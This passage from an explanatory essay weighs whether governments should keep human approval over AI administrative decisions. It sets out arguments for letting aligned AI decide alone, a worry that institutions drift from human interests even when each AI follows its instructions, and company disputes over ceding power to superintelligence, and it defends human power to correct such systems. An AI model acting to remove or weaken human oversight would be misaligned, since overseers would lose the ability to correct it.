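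Even if a country survives with its human reviewers in place, it could have little say in the world. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if only some countries forgo the benefits of AI, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore regard rules requiring human oversight as "stopgaps". The more burdensome such a rule is, the stronger the incentive to get around it, which is another reason to require humans to examine and approve only the decisions where their review matters most.

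Governments can also adopt the AI systems a rival uses without removing officials as the rival did. Bullock and colleagues propose "hybrid" institutions that use AI but keep meaningful human oversight, along with technical safeguards, regulation that adapts as the technology changes, and new ways for citizens to participate. Their proposal also guards against refusing AI altogether. If companies and private groups become far more capable than a slow government, people may stop turning to it, a danger they call the "absent Leviathan". For example, a planning office that reviews every file perfectly but takes five years to answer can't protect people from a developer who builds without permission.

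### Should AI eventually decide alone?

Some people think human approval should end once AI is capable enough and reliably tries to do what people want. Suppose such a system makes 100 mistakes in a million decisions. Officials who wrongly overturned one correct decision in a thousand would add about 1,000 mistakes. Even if they caught all 100 of the system's mistakes, their review would leave about 900 more people with a wrong decision and make everyone wait longer.

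Assadi also argues that letting AGI systems make the most important decisions might free people from competitive pressure, because the systems' goals need not change as generations die, and people could reset a system whose goals had drifted. If people had chosen those goals, Assadi would count the result as humanity choosing its future.

The main reply is that requiring human approval also preserves people's power to change course. A system that carried out what most British people wanted in 1950 would have gone on prosecuting gay men. Attitudes changed partly because people could refuse, protest and repeal the law. Supporters of handing decisions to AI can answer that a well-aligned system would follow people's changing values and accept correction. But somebody must still understand what the system is doing well enough to correct it, and have the authority to make the correction.

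A government may keep most of its power to change course without having an official approve every case, if the legislature can rewrite the system's instructions and enough independent officials can check the results and take over when necessary. But a legislature acts slowly and usually by majority, while an official who must approve a case can refuse immediately to protect one person whom the majority has overlooked. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions exactly.

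Nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems reliably well aligned. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". For now, the argument for ending human approval therefore applies only to a possible future system, and does not support removing officials on the grounds that today's software usually agrees with them.

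The question became a public dispute among AI companies two months later. Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

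Anthropic responded that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is sensible, but government administration falls on both sides of it. Deciding one benefit claim is a task, but deciding all of them, including the doubtful ones, is a large part of governing. The companies are also commercial rivals, so their leaders' public statements about human control are weak evidence of what they would sell to a ministry that asked for less of it.

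### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it concerns events that people could observe. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes and policy, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. More specific signs would help with sign-off:

| What to watch | If resistance fails | If governments can hold out |
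|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions that need examined approval | Grows with the economy | Grows with the population |
| Countries that keep approval, compared with similar ones that drop it | Fall further behind each year | Stay level, or a fixed distance behind |
| Government response to a serious automated failure | Pays compensation and keeps the system | Restores approval and keeps it when money is short |
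| Citizens' rights as revenue shifts from wages to AI profits | Shrink | Survive |
| Planted errors that officials catch | Fewer each year | About as many as before |

Comparing Germany and Austria could provide early evidence. They are neighbours with similar legal traditions, but Austria now allows automation that Germany forbids. If German agencies fall steadily further behind in speed and cost without making fewer mistakes, and firms begin to leave because of it, the case that resistance fails will look much stronger. If Austria's agencies are faster but nobody moves and German voters do not object, competition will look less important. The comparison would take years and would have to allow for other differences between the two economies.

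It is hardest to tell in time whether a government that has dropped human sign-off can restore it. An agency could test this in advance by having officials decide one class of cases without the system's drafts for a month each year, and recording how long the cases take and how many mistakes the officials make. If the results get worse every year, the agency is losing the ability to restore sign-off.
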